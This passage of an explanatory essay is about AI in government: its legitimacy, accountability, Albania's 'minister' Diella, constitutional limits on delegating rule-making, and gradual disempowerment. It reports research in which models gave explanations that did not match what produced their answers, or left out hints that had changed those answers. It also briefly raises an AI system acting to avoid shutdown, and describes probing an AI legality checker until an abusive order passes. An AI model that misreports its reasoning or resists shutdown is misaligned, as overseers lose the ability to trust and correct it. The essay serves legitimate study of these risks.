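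Danaher then looks for ways to keep the algorithms while involving people. The most obvious is human review of the decisions, which a 1995 European directive already required in many cases. He objects that even diligent reviewers can't assess a system nobody can interpret. If only a few specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to trust them, which brings back rule by the knowledgeable.

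Another idea is to enhance people's minds with drugs or implants. Danaher defended this in an earlier paper as a way to keep an elite from taking over. He finds it too weak against algorithms, because raising everyone to the level of the cleverest human wouldn't help them follow a calculation over billions of records. He sees some promise in combining enhancement with review. The law could permit only systems that the most capable people understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to that level. This would require inventing the technology, distributing it to everyone, and providing a great deal of public education.

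Citizens could also record their dealings with officials so that they have evidence when they complain. The engineer Steve Mann calls this sousveillance, or surveillance from below. Ruth could film an inspector who invented a fault in her wiring, but a recording wouldn't explain an order that came out of a model.

The last idea is to give everyone an AI partner that interprets the other systems for them. Danaher, writing before chatbots, objected that the benefits of data mining go to whoever owns large datasets. That objection is weaker now, because Ruth can paste the order into a chatbot and ask what it means without owning any data. His worry that other people build the partners is still relevant, since the same company might have made both the chatbot and the housing system. He also noticed that in teams of humans and chess computers, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed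 the machine. A citizen who does best by deferring to her assistant isn't participating much. Some philosophers would reply that a tool can be part of a person's mind, but Danaher answers that using a calculator doesn't make anyone understand the calculation. He also considers merging people with the machines, which is still science fiction and might leave no individual citizens whose participation needed protecting.

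He ends up ruling out nearly everything except combining review with enhancement, partly because he sets a very demanding standard. Under it, citizens should understand public decisions without having to rely on experts.

### Whether present governments pass

No existing government meets that standard. Most tenants couldn't explain how their country's deposit rules came about, and neither could most of the MPs who approved them. Danaher concedes that people already depend on experts, but he sees this as a compromise to improve on. He expects AI to widen the gap between those who understand and those who don't.

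A better reply is that existing government is obscure to most people but not closed to them. A tenants' association can hire a lawyer to spend two weeks reading the statute, the minister's reasons and the court cases. Almost nobody does this, but the few who do can warn the rest, as critics of Robodebt did. On this weaker reading of Danaher's first step, a public decision must be open to scrutiny by people outside government whom ordinary citizens have some reason to trust. Present governments often meet this standard, and some AI systems could too.

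*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that an AI system couldn't rule legitimately if its reasoning were incomprehensible to people, meaning that they couldn't follow it even if they saw all of it. The paper distinguishes this from opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, a problem researchers may solve. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because the judge thinks in roughly the way the reader does. If an AI system governs better precisely because it reasons in ways people can't, more time and expert help won't enable them to follow its reasoning.

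Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes Danaher's argument on different grounds. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate when it leads the government to violate its duties to the public and the public's rights, but not in itself. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards by which we condemn a secretive minister apply less strongly to them.

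But a parliament decided to hand housing decisions to an AI, and a ministry runs the system. If they owed Ruth reasons before, they can't end that obligation by choosing a decision-maker that owes her nothing. Volkov's objection is stronger against a state with no humans left in charge, but even there he concludes only that critics need a different argument for calling such rule illegitimate.

### Reasons in plain language

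Unlike the systems Danaher had in mind, a language model can write Ruth a letter. The letter might say that the house has only one staircase, that five adults would take longer than the safe time to get out, and that a second exit would let her keep all five tenants. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) recommends short letters of this kind for decisions with serious consequences. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, he recommends that governments publish stable principles for the whole system and give people a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered.

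The letter gives Ruth the level of understanding Danaher asked for only if the factors it lists are the true ones. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the answer. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, didn't describe what the network had done.

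In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

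More encouragingly, the evaluation organisation METR found later that year that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it to use it, the written reasoning nearly always showed it doing so. A housing decision that weighs a dozen facts may therefore leave a better record than a snap judgment. All these models have since been superseded, and the written reasoning of newer ones may be more faithful. But the worrying cases for a government are those where a simple fact, such as the tenants' surnames, changes the decision and never appears in the letter.

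People also invent reasons for what they have done, so some philosophers argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, answers that a public explanation depends partly on things other people can check: the procedure the official followed and the evidence and rationale the official relied on.

AI may have an advantage here. Auditors could take 1,000 orders that cited a missing second staircase, add a staircase to each record and run the system again. If 400 of the houses still got the same limit, the missing staircase can't have been the deciding reason in those cases. Nobody can make a human inspector forget a house and judge it again with one fact changed. The state could also rule that an order lapses if the reason given in its letter turns out to be false or irrelevant.

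Ruth can't run that audit herself, though. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that people remain dependent on others under both popular remedies for opacity, which are to open up the system's workings or to tell people what would have changed the decision, as Ruth's letter does with the second exit. Pamuk would rather design explanations to help the public scrutinise those in power. For housing, this might mean publishing the audits, and how often each kind of reason failed, so that tenants' groups and opposition parties could use them.

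### Who rules

Lazar holds that power over others must pass three tests, concerning what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Competence meets only the first. Even if the letters are faithful, every order is open to appeal, and the results stay excellent, he would still question who holds the power. He writes that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator "just because he's a dictator."

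*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) illustrates the third test with the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. A central database of people's contacts would have helped health officials but harmed privacy. The apps needed Apple's and Google's cooperation to work well on most phones, and the companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies struck the right balance.

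He bases the three tests on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, by which he means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live. To explain why understanding matters to self-determination, he imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. Another person makes the same choices for reasons she understands. Their lives turn out equally well, but the second person governs her own life more. A country that follows a system it can't understand is like the person who follows horoscopes, even if the system is far more reliable than astrology.

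The argument from equality may be weaker against AI than against a dictator, who ranks above everyone else. If an AI system that no human controls gave orders to everybody, Ruth and the prime minister would both have to obey it, and neither would rank above the other. Lazar accepts that AI systems might hold power themselves, if they can substantially affect people, could act otherwise and are not under anyone's effective control. But most real systems will have a company or a ministry behind them, and the people in charge of it would rank above everyone else. Without any such controllers, citizens would be equals but would govern nothing, so they would have almost no self-determination.

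None of this rules out delegation. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that algorithmic power can be acceptable if it passes all three tests. Stone and Mittelstadt compare theories of the state's legitimacy and reach a compatible view. They find that consent can justify only a few automated systems. Ruth's case suggests why, since she never agreed to the housing system and can escape it only by giving up her business. They consider democratic authorisation more promising. If an elected parliament gave the system its powers and can take them away, Ruth has to obey it for the same reason she obeyed the old rules.

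Lazar thinks such authorisation fails unless people can tell who has the authority. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish but can't prove he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority. He also compares authorisation to consent, which counts for little when people don't know what they are consenting to. A vote to let AI write housing rules would meet his condition if any reasonably competent citizen could find out what the system may do, on what grounds and under whose control. Members who approved it only because the ministry promised lower rents would have authorised something they knew very little about.

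### The case for judging by results

Lazar names the philosopher Richard Arneson as someone who disagrees with him about competence. In a 2003 article, Arneson defended a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy. On such an account, democracy has a claim to rule because it has governed better than kings and generals, and it would lose that claim to anything that governed better.

This position is stronger than critics of rule by experts tend to admit. Suppose the housing system prevents 300 deaths a year. A parliament that took back the rules for the sake of self-government would have to justify those deaths to the bereaved families every year. Each citizen would regain perhaps one vote among 40 million, in elections where housing is one of fifty subjects. That share of control over the building code is too small to justify letting people die.

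A careful instrumentalist can also count having a say as a result that matters, if people value it. It is then hard to imagine AI rules that are better by every agreed measure, because a system that leaves people without a say does not do better on that one. Leaving that measure out would ignore something many people care about. Once it is included, the two sides are arguing about how much better the other results must be to justify giving up a say. Someone might give up control of the building code to save 300 lives a year but not to save three, and a defender of the mixed theory could say the same.

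Citizens can judge AI rule by its results only if they know what the results are. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. Hikers can follow a mountain guide on this basis without understanding his route, because they can see that he gets people down alive. Rost calls this argument the most promising defence of AI rule, but warns that it weakens as the gap in ability between the system and its overseers grows. People would have to compare life under the system with life without it, while the system was changing everything they might compare. If the system far exceeded its overseers, it might also be the only one able to judge whether the official measures still captured what people valued, and its legitimacy would then depend on its own evaluation.

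Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six conditions that political theorists and AI safety researchers set for those who govern. The constitution confines the authority to one field, and Rost assumes that it is trying to do its job. It still fails four of the six for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping the authority within its field and letting the country carry on if it breaks down. The other two are that citizens can't assess its reasons or effectively contest its power. Rost thinks fixing these would require new political theory.

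Rost also argues that an AI system nobody could evaluate would weaken all the usual safeguards at once. A central bank can be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and judge the answers with help from their own economists, and politicians can eventually appoint someone else. Each safeguard makes up for gaps in the others, but all of them rely on overseers who can evaluate performance for themselves.

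Some results are easier to judge. Coroners can count deaths in fires without relying on the housing system, and a country could let the system run half its towns, chosen by lot, and compare the two halves. Lazar accepts that patients may reasonably choose a treatment nobody can explain if trials show that it works, since they can also trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. He contrasts this with a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest. Nobody will learn what that defendant would have done if released. The argument from results is therefore far stronger for fire safety than for bail, and it hardly works where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

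### What people say they would accept

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how big a role AI should play in various tasks. About six in ten said it should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. About seven in ten wanted it to have at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefit claims. Americans seem more comfortable with AI that helps enforce rules than with AI that chooses them.

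In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about AI judges. Participants generally thought human judges were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and a decision they could interpret, and an AI judge that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. Participants appear to have cared about the features of a procedure that proceduralists emphasise.

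In a 2021 survey, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51 percent of respondents were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of Britons were against. In China 75 percent approved, and in the United States 60 percent disapproved.

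Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to assess different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents tended to see an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about equally whether politicians decided alone or together with the system, but they thought citizens had the most say under the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone.

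In 2019 the same Spanish university asked more than 2,500 Europeans whether they favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25 percent did. Support probably didn't double in two years. The later question was about giving AI some seats in parliament, and people who are fed up with their politicians may like the idea of having fewer of them.

This is one reason not to treat acceptance as legitimacy. A respondent who prefers an imaginary AI to the present government has expressed an opinion about both, but hasn't authorised anything and so has no authorisation to withdraw if the AI disappoints. A majority's approval also doesn't give Ruth a reason to obey. People have accepted kings, official churches and husbands' legal power over wives, often because they knew nothing else. Legitimacy can also exist without acceptance, as when a legitimate government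 raises a tax that nearly everyone hates.

Abiri instead follows sociologists in calling power legitimate when the people under it widely believe that it is rightful. Surveys do measure something close to legitimacy in this sense, and people who regard an authority as rightful tend to obey it without being forced. He points to social media companies, which gave far more people the means to publish and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge of public speech. A perfectly benevolent AI could meet the same reaction. To prevent this, he proposes that recognised public institutions set the rules, explain them in forms that people in each country find credible, and guarantee impartial review.

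These measures could make an AI system more legitimate in both senses, or only in his. Suppose 80 percent of the country comes to accept the housing system because its letters sound reasonable. Auditors then rerun the cases and find that in a third of them the stated reason made no difference to the order. Before the audit, the public really did accept the system, but they thought it decided cases for the reasons given in its letters.

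## Who answers for AI-made rules, and what constitutions allow

Suppose the housing system's auditors publish their finding that in a third of cases the stated reason made no difference to the order. Ruth has already told one of her tenants to leave. She wants somebody to explain what went wrong, and to face consequences if the explanation is poor.

Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of the Dutch grants office, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

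If the actor is an AI system, the first parts of this relation survive in a weakened form. The system can answer questions at any hour, though its answers may not describe what it did, and a committee with good auditors can judge them. But nobody can fine, dismiss or shame a program. A ministry can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent further mistakes. An official who fears for her job also takes more care beforehand, whereas the housing system doesn't count staircases more carefully because a committee might shut it down. (A system that did act to avoid being shut down would be a bigger worry.)

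### The minister who answers for everything

The obvious remedy is to make a person answer for whatever the system does. British ministers already answer to Parliament for their departments. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of Crichel Down, farmland the state had taken for bombing practice. The home secretary then told the Commons that ministers must defend officials who carry out their policies and accept responsibility for those officials' ordinary mistakes. He said ministers need not defend conduct they disapprove of and knew nothing about, but they must still account for it to Parliament and can discipline the official.

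When an AI system makes the rules, there is no official to discipline, so the minister alone is responsible. If the system makes 10,000 rule changes a month, she answers for 120,000 a year. If she worked 250 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she would have one minute for each. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, because the person shields the system from blame much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

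One way to tell whether the minister is responsible or merely available for blame is to ask what she could have done differently. If one licence condition among the 120,000 bankrupts a ferry company, she may have had no way to prevent it. But she could have refused to buy an untested system, read the audit that warned about it, or kept enough staff to take over when it failed. Robodebt was a failure that could have been avoided, because lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging might be unlawful. A minister can reasonably answer for choosing, checking and keeping a system, even if she can't answer for each rule it makes.

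Some people would hold the minister to account even if she did nothing wrong. Employers in many countries must pay for harm their employees do at work, even when the employer is not at fault, and this gives them a reason to hire carefully. A minister who knew that any disaster would end her career might insist on better tests and a working off switch, but she would also have a strong reason to hide disasters. It seems better to separate compensation from dismissal. The state should compensate Ruth's tenant whoever was at fault, and the minister should lose her post only for what she knew or could have found out. "Could have found out" has to be a demanding standard, or her safest course would be never to order an audit.

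Legislators are harder to hold to account. A member who voted for the Act that set up the system shares that decision with hundreds of colleagues, and voters also judge her on taxes, hospitals and her party leader. Still, she can vote to repeal the Act or call for an inquiry, and she is responsible if she does neither after seeing the audit. The company that supplied the model can say the ministry gave it bad instructions, while the ministry says the company's last update caused the fault. A contract can specify in advance who pays, but Parliament cannot directly dismiss the company's engineers.

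### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's government is famous for having appointed an AI minister. In law, it appointed a prime minister with an extra duty.

Albania launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians request official documents. The state's information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", the Tirana Times reported.

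Two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet, gave this announcement legal form by making the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Diella addressed parliament in Rama's speaking time for this reason. The speech included a complaint that people had hurt Diella by calling it unconstitutional.

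Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the passages from the decrees. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had created a new ministry, which only parliament could do. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026.

The court rejected all three grounds on which it might have heard the case, so it didn't rule on whether the arrangement was constitutional. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement. The passages concerned one person, Rama, so they weren't general rules that the court could review. The 39 members couldn't bring a dispute over powers, because nobody had taken a power that belonged to them. And the court couldn't check whether Diella was eligible for office,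 because Diella didn't hold one. The court agreed with the opposition that software wasn't a minister, which is partly why the opposition lost. The full judgment, published in November, describes Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

The judgment also lays down the general principles that AI can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power by law always answers for its use. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight, and a way to suspend them if somebody may have tampered with the data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped after the first ground.

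Two other judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have decided the case itself. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They didn't accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

If Diella compares two bids for a road and recommends the worse one, the court's principle makes the official with the legal power to award the contract responsible for the award. The wording of the decrees makes Rama responsible for how Diella works. The official can say that she trusted the prime minister's system, and Rama can say that he never saw the bids.

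Diella probably hasn't decided a tender yet. The court described it as a tool for processing procurement data, but the government mostly describes that work as something still to come. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes a November 2026 video message in which Diella's fourth version claimed 20,000 exchanges a day with citizens who wanted documents, and called procurement a task it had been given. None of this mentions a tender that Diella has decided.

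Prosecutors suspect leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Diella's own development isn't among the suspect tenders, and no court has convicted anyone, according to *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Anila Bisha, the actor who gave Diella its face and voice, is suing for €1 million because she agreed to play a website assistant, not a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but let Bisha's case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

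In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. So far Diella's title has, if anything, made the state less accountable, because it suggests that somebody other than Rama holds the job.

### Whether software can hold office

Most constitutions rule out AI legislators without mentioning them. The US Constitution, for example, bars any "Person" under 25 from sitting in the House of Representatives, wording that requires a candidate to be a person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws explicitly denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features.

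These laws do little to stop an office-holder from obeying a machine. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a chatbot wasn't a qualified voter and so couldn't run. The local clerk put Miller's name on the ballot instead, and he lost badly. If he had won, he would have met the formal requirements for the office while signing whatever VIC recommended.

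No country appears to require a human to write its legislation. ChatGPT wrote Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters, but the ordinance was valid because elected councillors adopted it. A ban on AI drafts would be hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably tell which clauses of a bill an aide wrote and which a model suggested. Because the law generally requires only that humans adopt legislation, the remaining question is how much of their own power legislators may give away through the laws they adopt.

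### What a legislature may hand over

The Act that lets an AI system decide every night how big a second-hand website must be before it has to report its sellers' earnings might be constitutional in some countries but not in others.

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let others fill in the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only in 1935. An instruction to reduce tax evasion without harming small firms would probably pass.

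The Court has been stricter about delegating power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners fix wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission approved them.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) tested both limits. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Every quarter a private non-profit company estimates how much the fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had passed it on to the company. The Court rejected both claims by six votes to three. Congress had said what the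 money was for and that the amount should be "sufficient", which the majority read as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. The majority also found that the FCC had kept its power to set the charge, because the company only advised it.

Under the FCC's own rules, however, the company's figures count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. An American agency could therefore argue that an AI system may propose tonight's threshold as long as officials keep the right to reject it. American courts don't seem to have ruled on this. A statute that let a company's model make the final decision, with no agency above it, would look much more like *Carter Coal*. The doctrine protects only the agency's formal authority, so an agency that never rejects anything would still satisfy it.

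Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is stricter. A statute that delegates rule-making must specify the content, purpose and extent of the power. The power can go only to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments, so an AI system can't receive it. A minister would have to issue the threshold, though software might calculate it.

German courts also require parliament to decide essential matters itself, especially those that affect fundamental rights. In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the decision to introduce sex education in schools belonged to the legislature, which could leave the lesson plans to others. In 2023 it found that the laws allowing police in Hesse and Hamburg to link and analyse data set too few limits. It saw a particular danger in learning systems, which can develop their own patterns for picking out suspects.

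If a German statute allowed a minister to set the reporting threshold anywhere between the euro equivalents of £500,000 and £2 million, an AI system could probably help the minister adjust it within those limits. It couldn't decide on what grounds the state may search a home. The doctrine that parliament must decide essential matters itself is harder to apply to many small changes. Each of 10,000 changes to housing rules might be inessential, but together they could determine who can afford to live in Munich. A court that examines one provision at a time might never find one that parliament had to decide.

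France's Constitutional Council has ruled that public bodies can't base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the control and validation of the official in charge. The Council was reviewing a 2018 law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that the state was giving up its power to make rules, but the Council upheld the law because officials would define the rules and criteria in advance. It also noted that the public body must disclose that an algorithm made the decision, and that the person can appeal to an official who may not rely on the algorithm alone. The official in charge must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case.

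A French official could therefore use a computer to fine a website under a fixed threshold or formula. If the system had changed the threshold and nobody had validated the change, it couldn't impose the fine by itself. A language model doesn't revise itself in the way the Council feared, because its parameters stay the same once its developers finish training it. But an official who can't explain in detail how the model reached a decision would seem to fail the Council's other condition. The ruling also covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't stop a ministry from asking a model what the threshold should be and adopting the answer.

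### Decisions about one person

European Union law has the same gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It can protect a website owner from an automatic fine, but not from the rule the fine enforces, because a general rule isn't a decision about her.

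Where it applies, Article 22 reaches further than the American doctrine. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Court looked at what actually determined the outcome, even if the lender's employee formally had the final say. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would still apply to a tax system's output if an official approved whatever the system flagged.

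Governments can avoid the ban by passing a law that authorises the automated decisions and includes suitable safeguards. For them, Article 22 is mostly a duty to get parliament's consent first, which Robodebt's designers did not do. Britain has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits automated decisions if people learn of the decision, can contest it and can get a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data.

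The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, including systems that help decide who gets welfare benefits or help judges apply the law. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The requirements don't yet apply to the uses just mentioned, because in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027. Green's survey of oversight policies suggests that a law can't give reviewers these abilities just by requiring them. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out drafting legislation.

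### When the next government inherits the system

Most of these safeguards require officials to write criteria down, apply them consistently and keep records. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that these practices can also help a later government abuse its power.

The housing ministry could have a second AI system that checks every draft order for legality and either passes or flags it. Suppose a new government wants to drive opposition voters out of a marginal town. Its first draft cuts the number of tenants allowed in three named districts, and the checker flags it. The second applies the cut to houses near the railway and is also flagged. The third applies it to houses with one staircase and a shared kitchen, most of which are in those districts, and it passes. In a ministry run by people, the minister would have had to persuade dozens of officials, any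 of whom could have refused or told a journalist.

Peterson uses the term "alignment surface" for the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged. A government can find this boundary by trial and error. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing and being seriously harmful, and a harmful order has a 50 percent chance of surviving in court long enough to matter. Each attempt then has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding. If the government can make 20 attempts in each of ten policy areas, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If it can make only five attempts in each area, the chance falls to 22 percent. If faster courts also halve a harmful order's chance of surviving that long, it falls to 12 percent.

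These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the model's safeguards work. The safeguards limit the number of attempts, keep the people who run the checker separate from those who use its answers, and speed up appeals. Expanding the system works against these safeguards because each new policy area gives the government more opportunities to try.

The model also has a result about codification, meaning how far an agency standardises its checks. Standard checks make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but they also make the boundary easier to learn. If F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and p the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds, the chance that at least one does is

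1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p).

In this illustration, which follows the model's assumptions, each step towards full codification prevents less open abuse than the one before:

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half | 12.5% | 22% | 32% |
| Full | 0% | 39% | 39% |

The early reforms make the country safer, but later ones make it more dangerous, even though they also look like better oversight. Peterson adds that a government under pressure to save money may expand its use of AI beyond the safe point, and that later governments may be unable to fully reverse the expansion even after the pressure has gone.

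The model is theoretical and uses no data on real governments, and its turning point depends on the assumption that codification has diminishing returns against open abuse. Peterson accepts that a clever minister can also learn the rulebooks of a human bureaucracy. An AI checker differs in being broader and more obedient, since one system can cover many fields and will review as many drafts as a minister submits.

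In Peterson's model, records that let outsiders examine and challenge decisions always reduce the danger, while standard criteria that insiders can test repeatedly increase it. The argument therefore need not count against the Robodebt commission's recommendation to publish the rules behind automated decisions. Reforms usually combine such records and criteria, but a ministry could separate them by limiting how often anyone may submit a draft to the checker and sending every attempt to the opposition and the courts. A judge deciding whether the order about staircases was really about fire safety could then read the two earlier drafts.

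## What makes governments heed their citizens

If a judge quashes a housing ministry's order, the ministry has to obey, just as a government that loses an election has to leave office, although neither judges nor voters command soldiers. One explanation is that governments need many people to cooperate with them, and people may stop cooperating with a government that ignores courts and elections. If AI systems took over those people's work, a government could keep holding elections without caring much about what voters wanted.

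### What states get from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work in all three, without any sudden seizure of power.

One argument about the state begins with what governments get from citizens. People pay taxes, mostly without being forced to, and staff the offices that carry out the law. They also serve as police and soldiers, who may side with the population if the government treats it too badly.

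The next premise is that this dependence makes governments, even dictatorships to some extent, responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more inclusive institutions to rulers' need for resources and recruits. A state has a reason to build schools when its economy needs educated workers, and to extend political rights when its army needs willing soldiers. The United States, for instance, lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

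AI reduces governments' dependence on their citizens. Profits from AI could replace wages as the main source of tax, software could run the offices, and automated surveillance and weapons could do much of the work of police and soldiers. Even if nobody wanted to weaken voters, governments would have ordinary reasons to make each change. They could keep up with rival states, save money, and avoid relying on people who might take bribes or build their own power bases.

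Suppose, for illustration, that taxes on people's work and spending bring in 80 percent of a government's revenue, and everyone pays about the same. If a fifth of the population goes on strike and stops paying, the government loses 16 percent of its revenue. If those taxes bring in only 10 percent, because AI companies pay the rest, the same strike costs it 2 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that democratic procedures could continue while losing their effect. They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, the state may look better than today's, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Politicians still formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the absolute form, people also lose basic freedoms. The state pursues its own survival, only machines can understand its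 laws, and it treats human involvement as a security risk.

In the first case, a retired nurse might notice little wrong, since her generous pension arrives on time. In the second, the state cuts her pension and she can do nothing about it. But she may have had almost as little power to stop a cut in the first case, so a population's comfort isn't evidence that the state still has to listen to it.

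The premise about responsiveness is the weakest part of the argument as stated. Slave owners depended on slaves' work but gave them no say, so dependence helps people only if they can withhold what the powerful need. People may also not need this kind of leverage. Pensioners supply few soldiers and little labour, yet Swedish politicians hurried to soften the pension cut of 2010, presumably because pensioners vote.

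A defender of the argument would reply that pensioners' votes count because a government that cancelled elections would face trouble from everyone else, including its own officials and troops. On that view, votes get their force from people's ability to withhold work and obedience. This is hard to test while every democracy still needs its people, but some governments already need little money from their citizens.

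### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state relies largely on outside income, such as payments for oil, instead of taxing its population. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states to illustrate what happens when governments need citizens less, but they don't test whether the example holds. Political scientists have been testing it for about 25 years and still disagree.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports relative to the size of its economy five years earlier, allowing for income and several other differences. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East.

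Ross found at least some support for three explanations of why oil wealth hinders democracy. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend freely, which takes away one reason for citizens to demand a say. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And an oil economy may never move many people into the factories and offices where they would gain education and learn to organise. AI could plausibly have all three effects.

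Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil differ from others in many ways that such comparisons miss. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when oil was struck there in 1938. They therefore followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800 up to 2006, and asked whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In general they didn't, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic.

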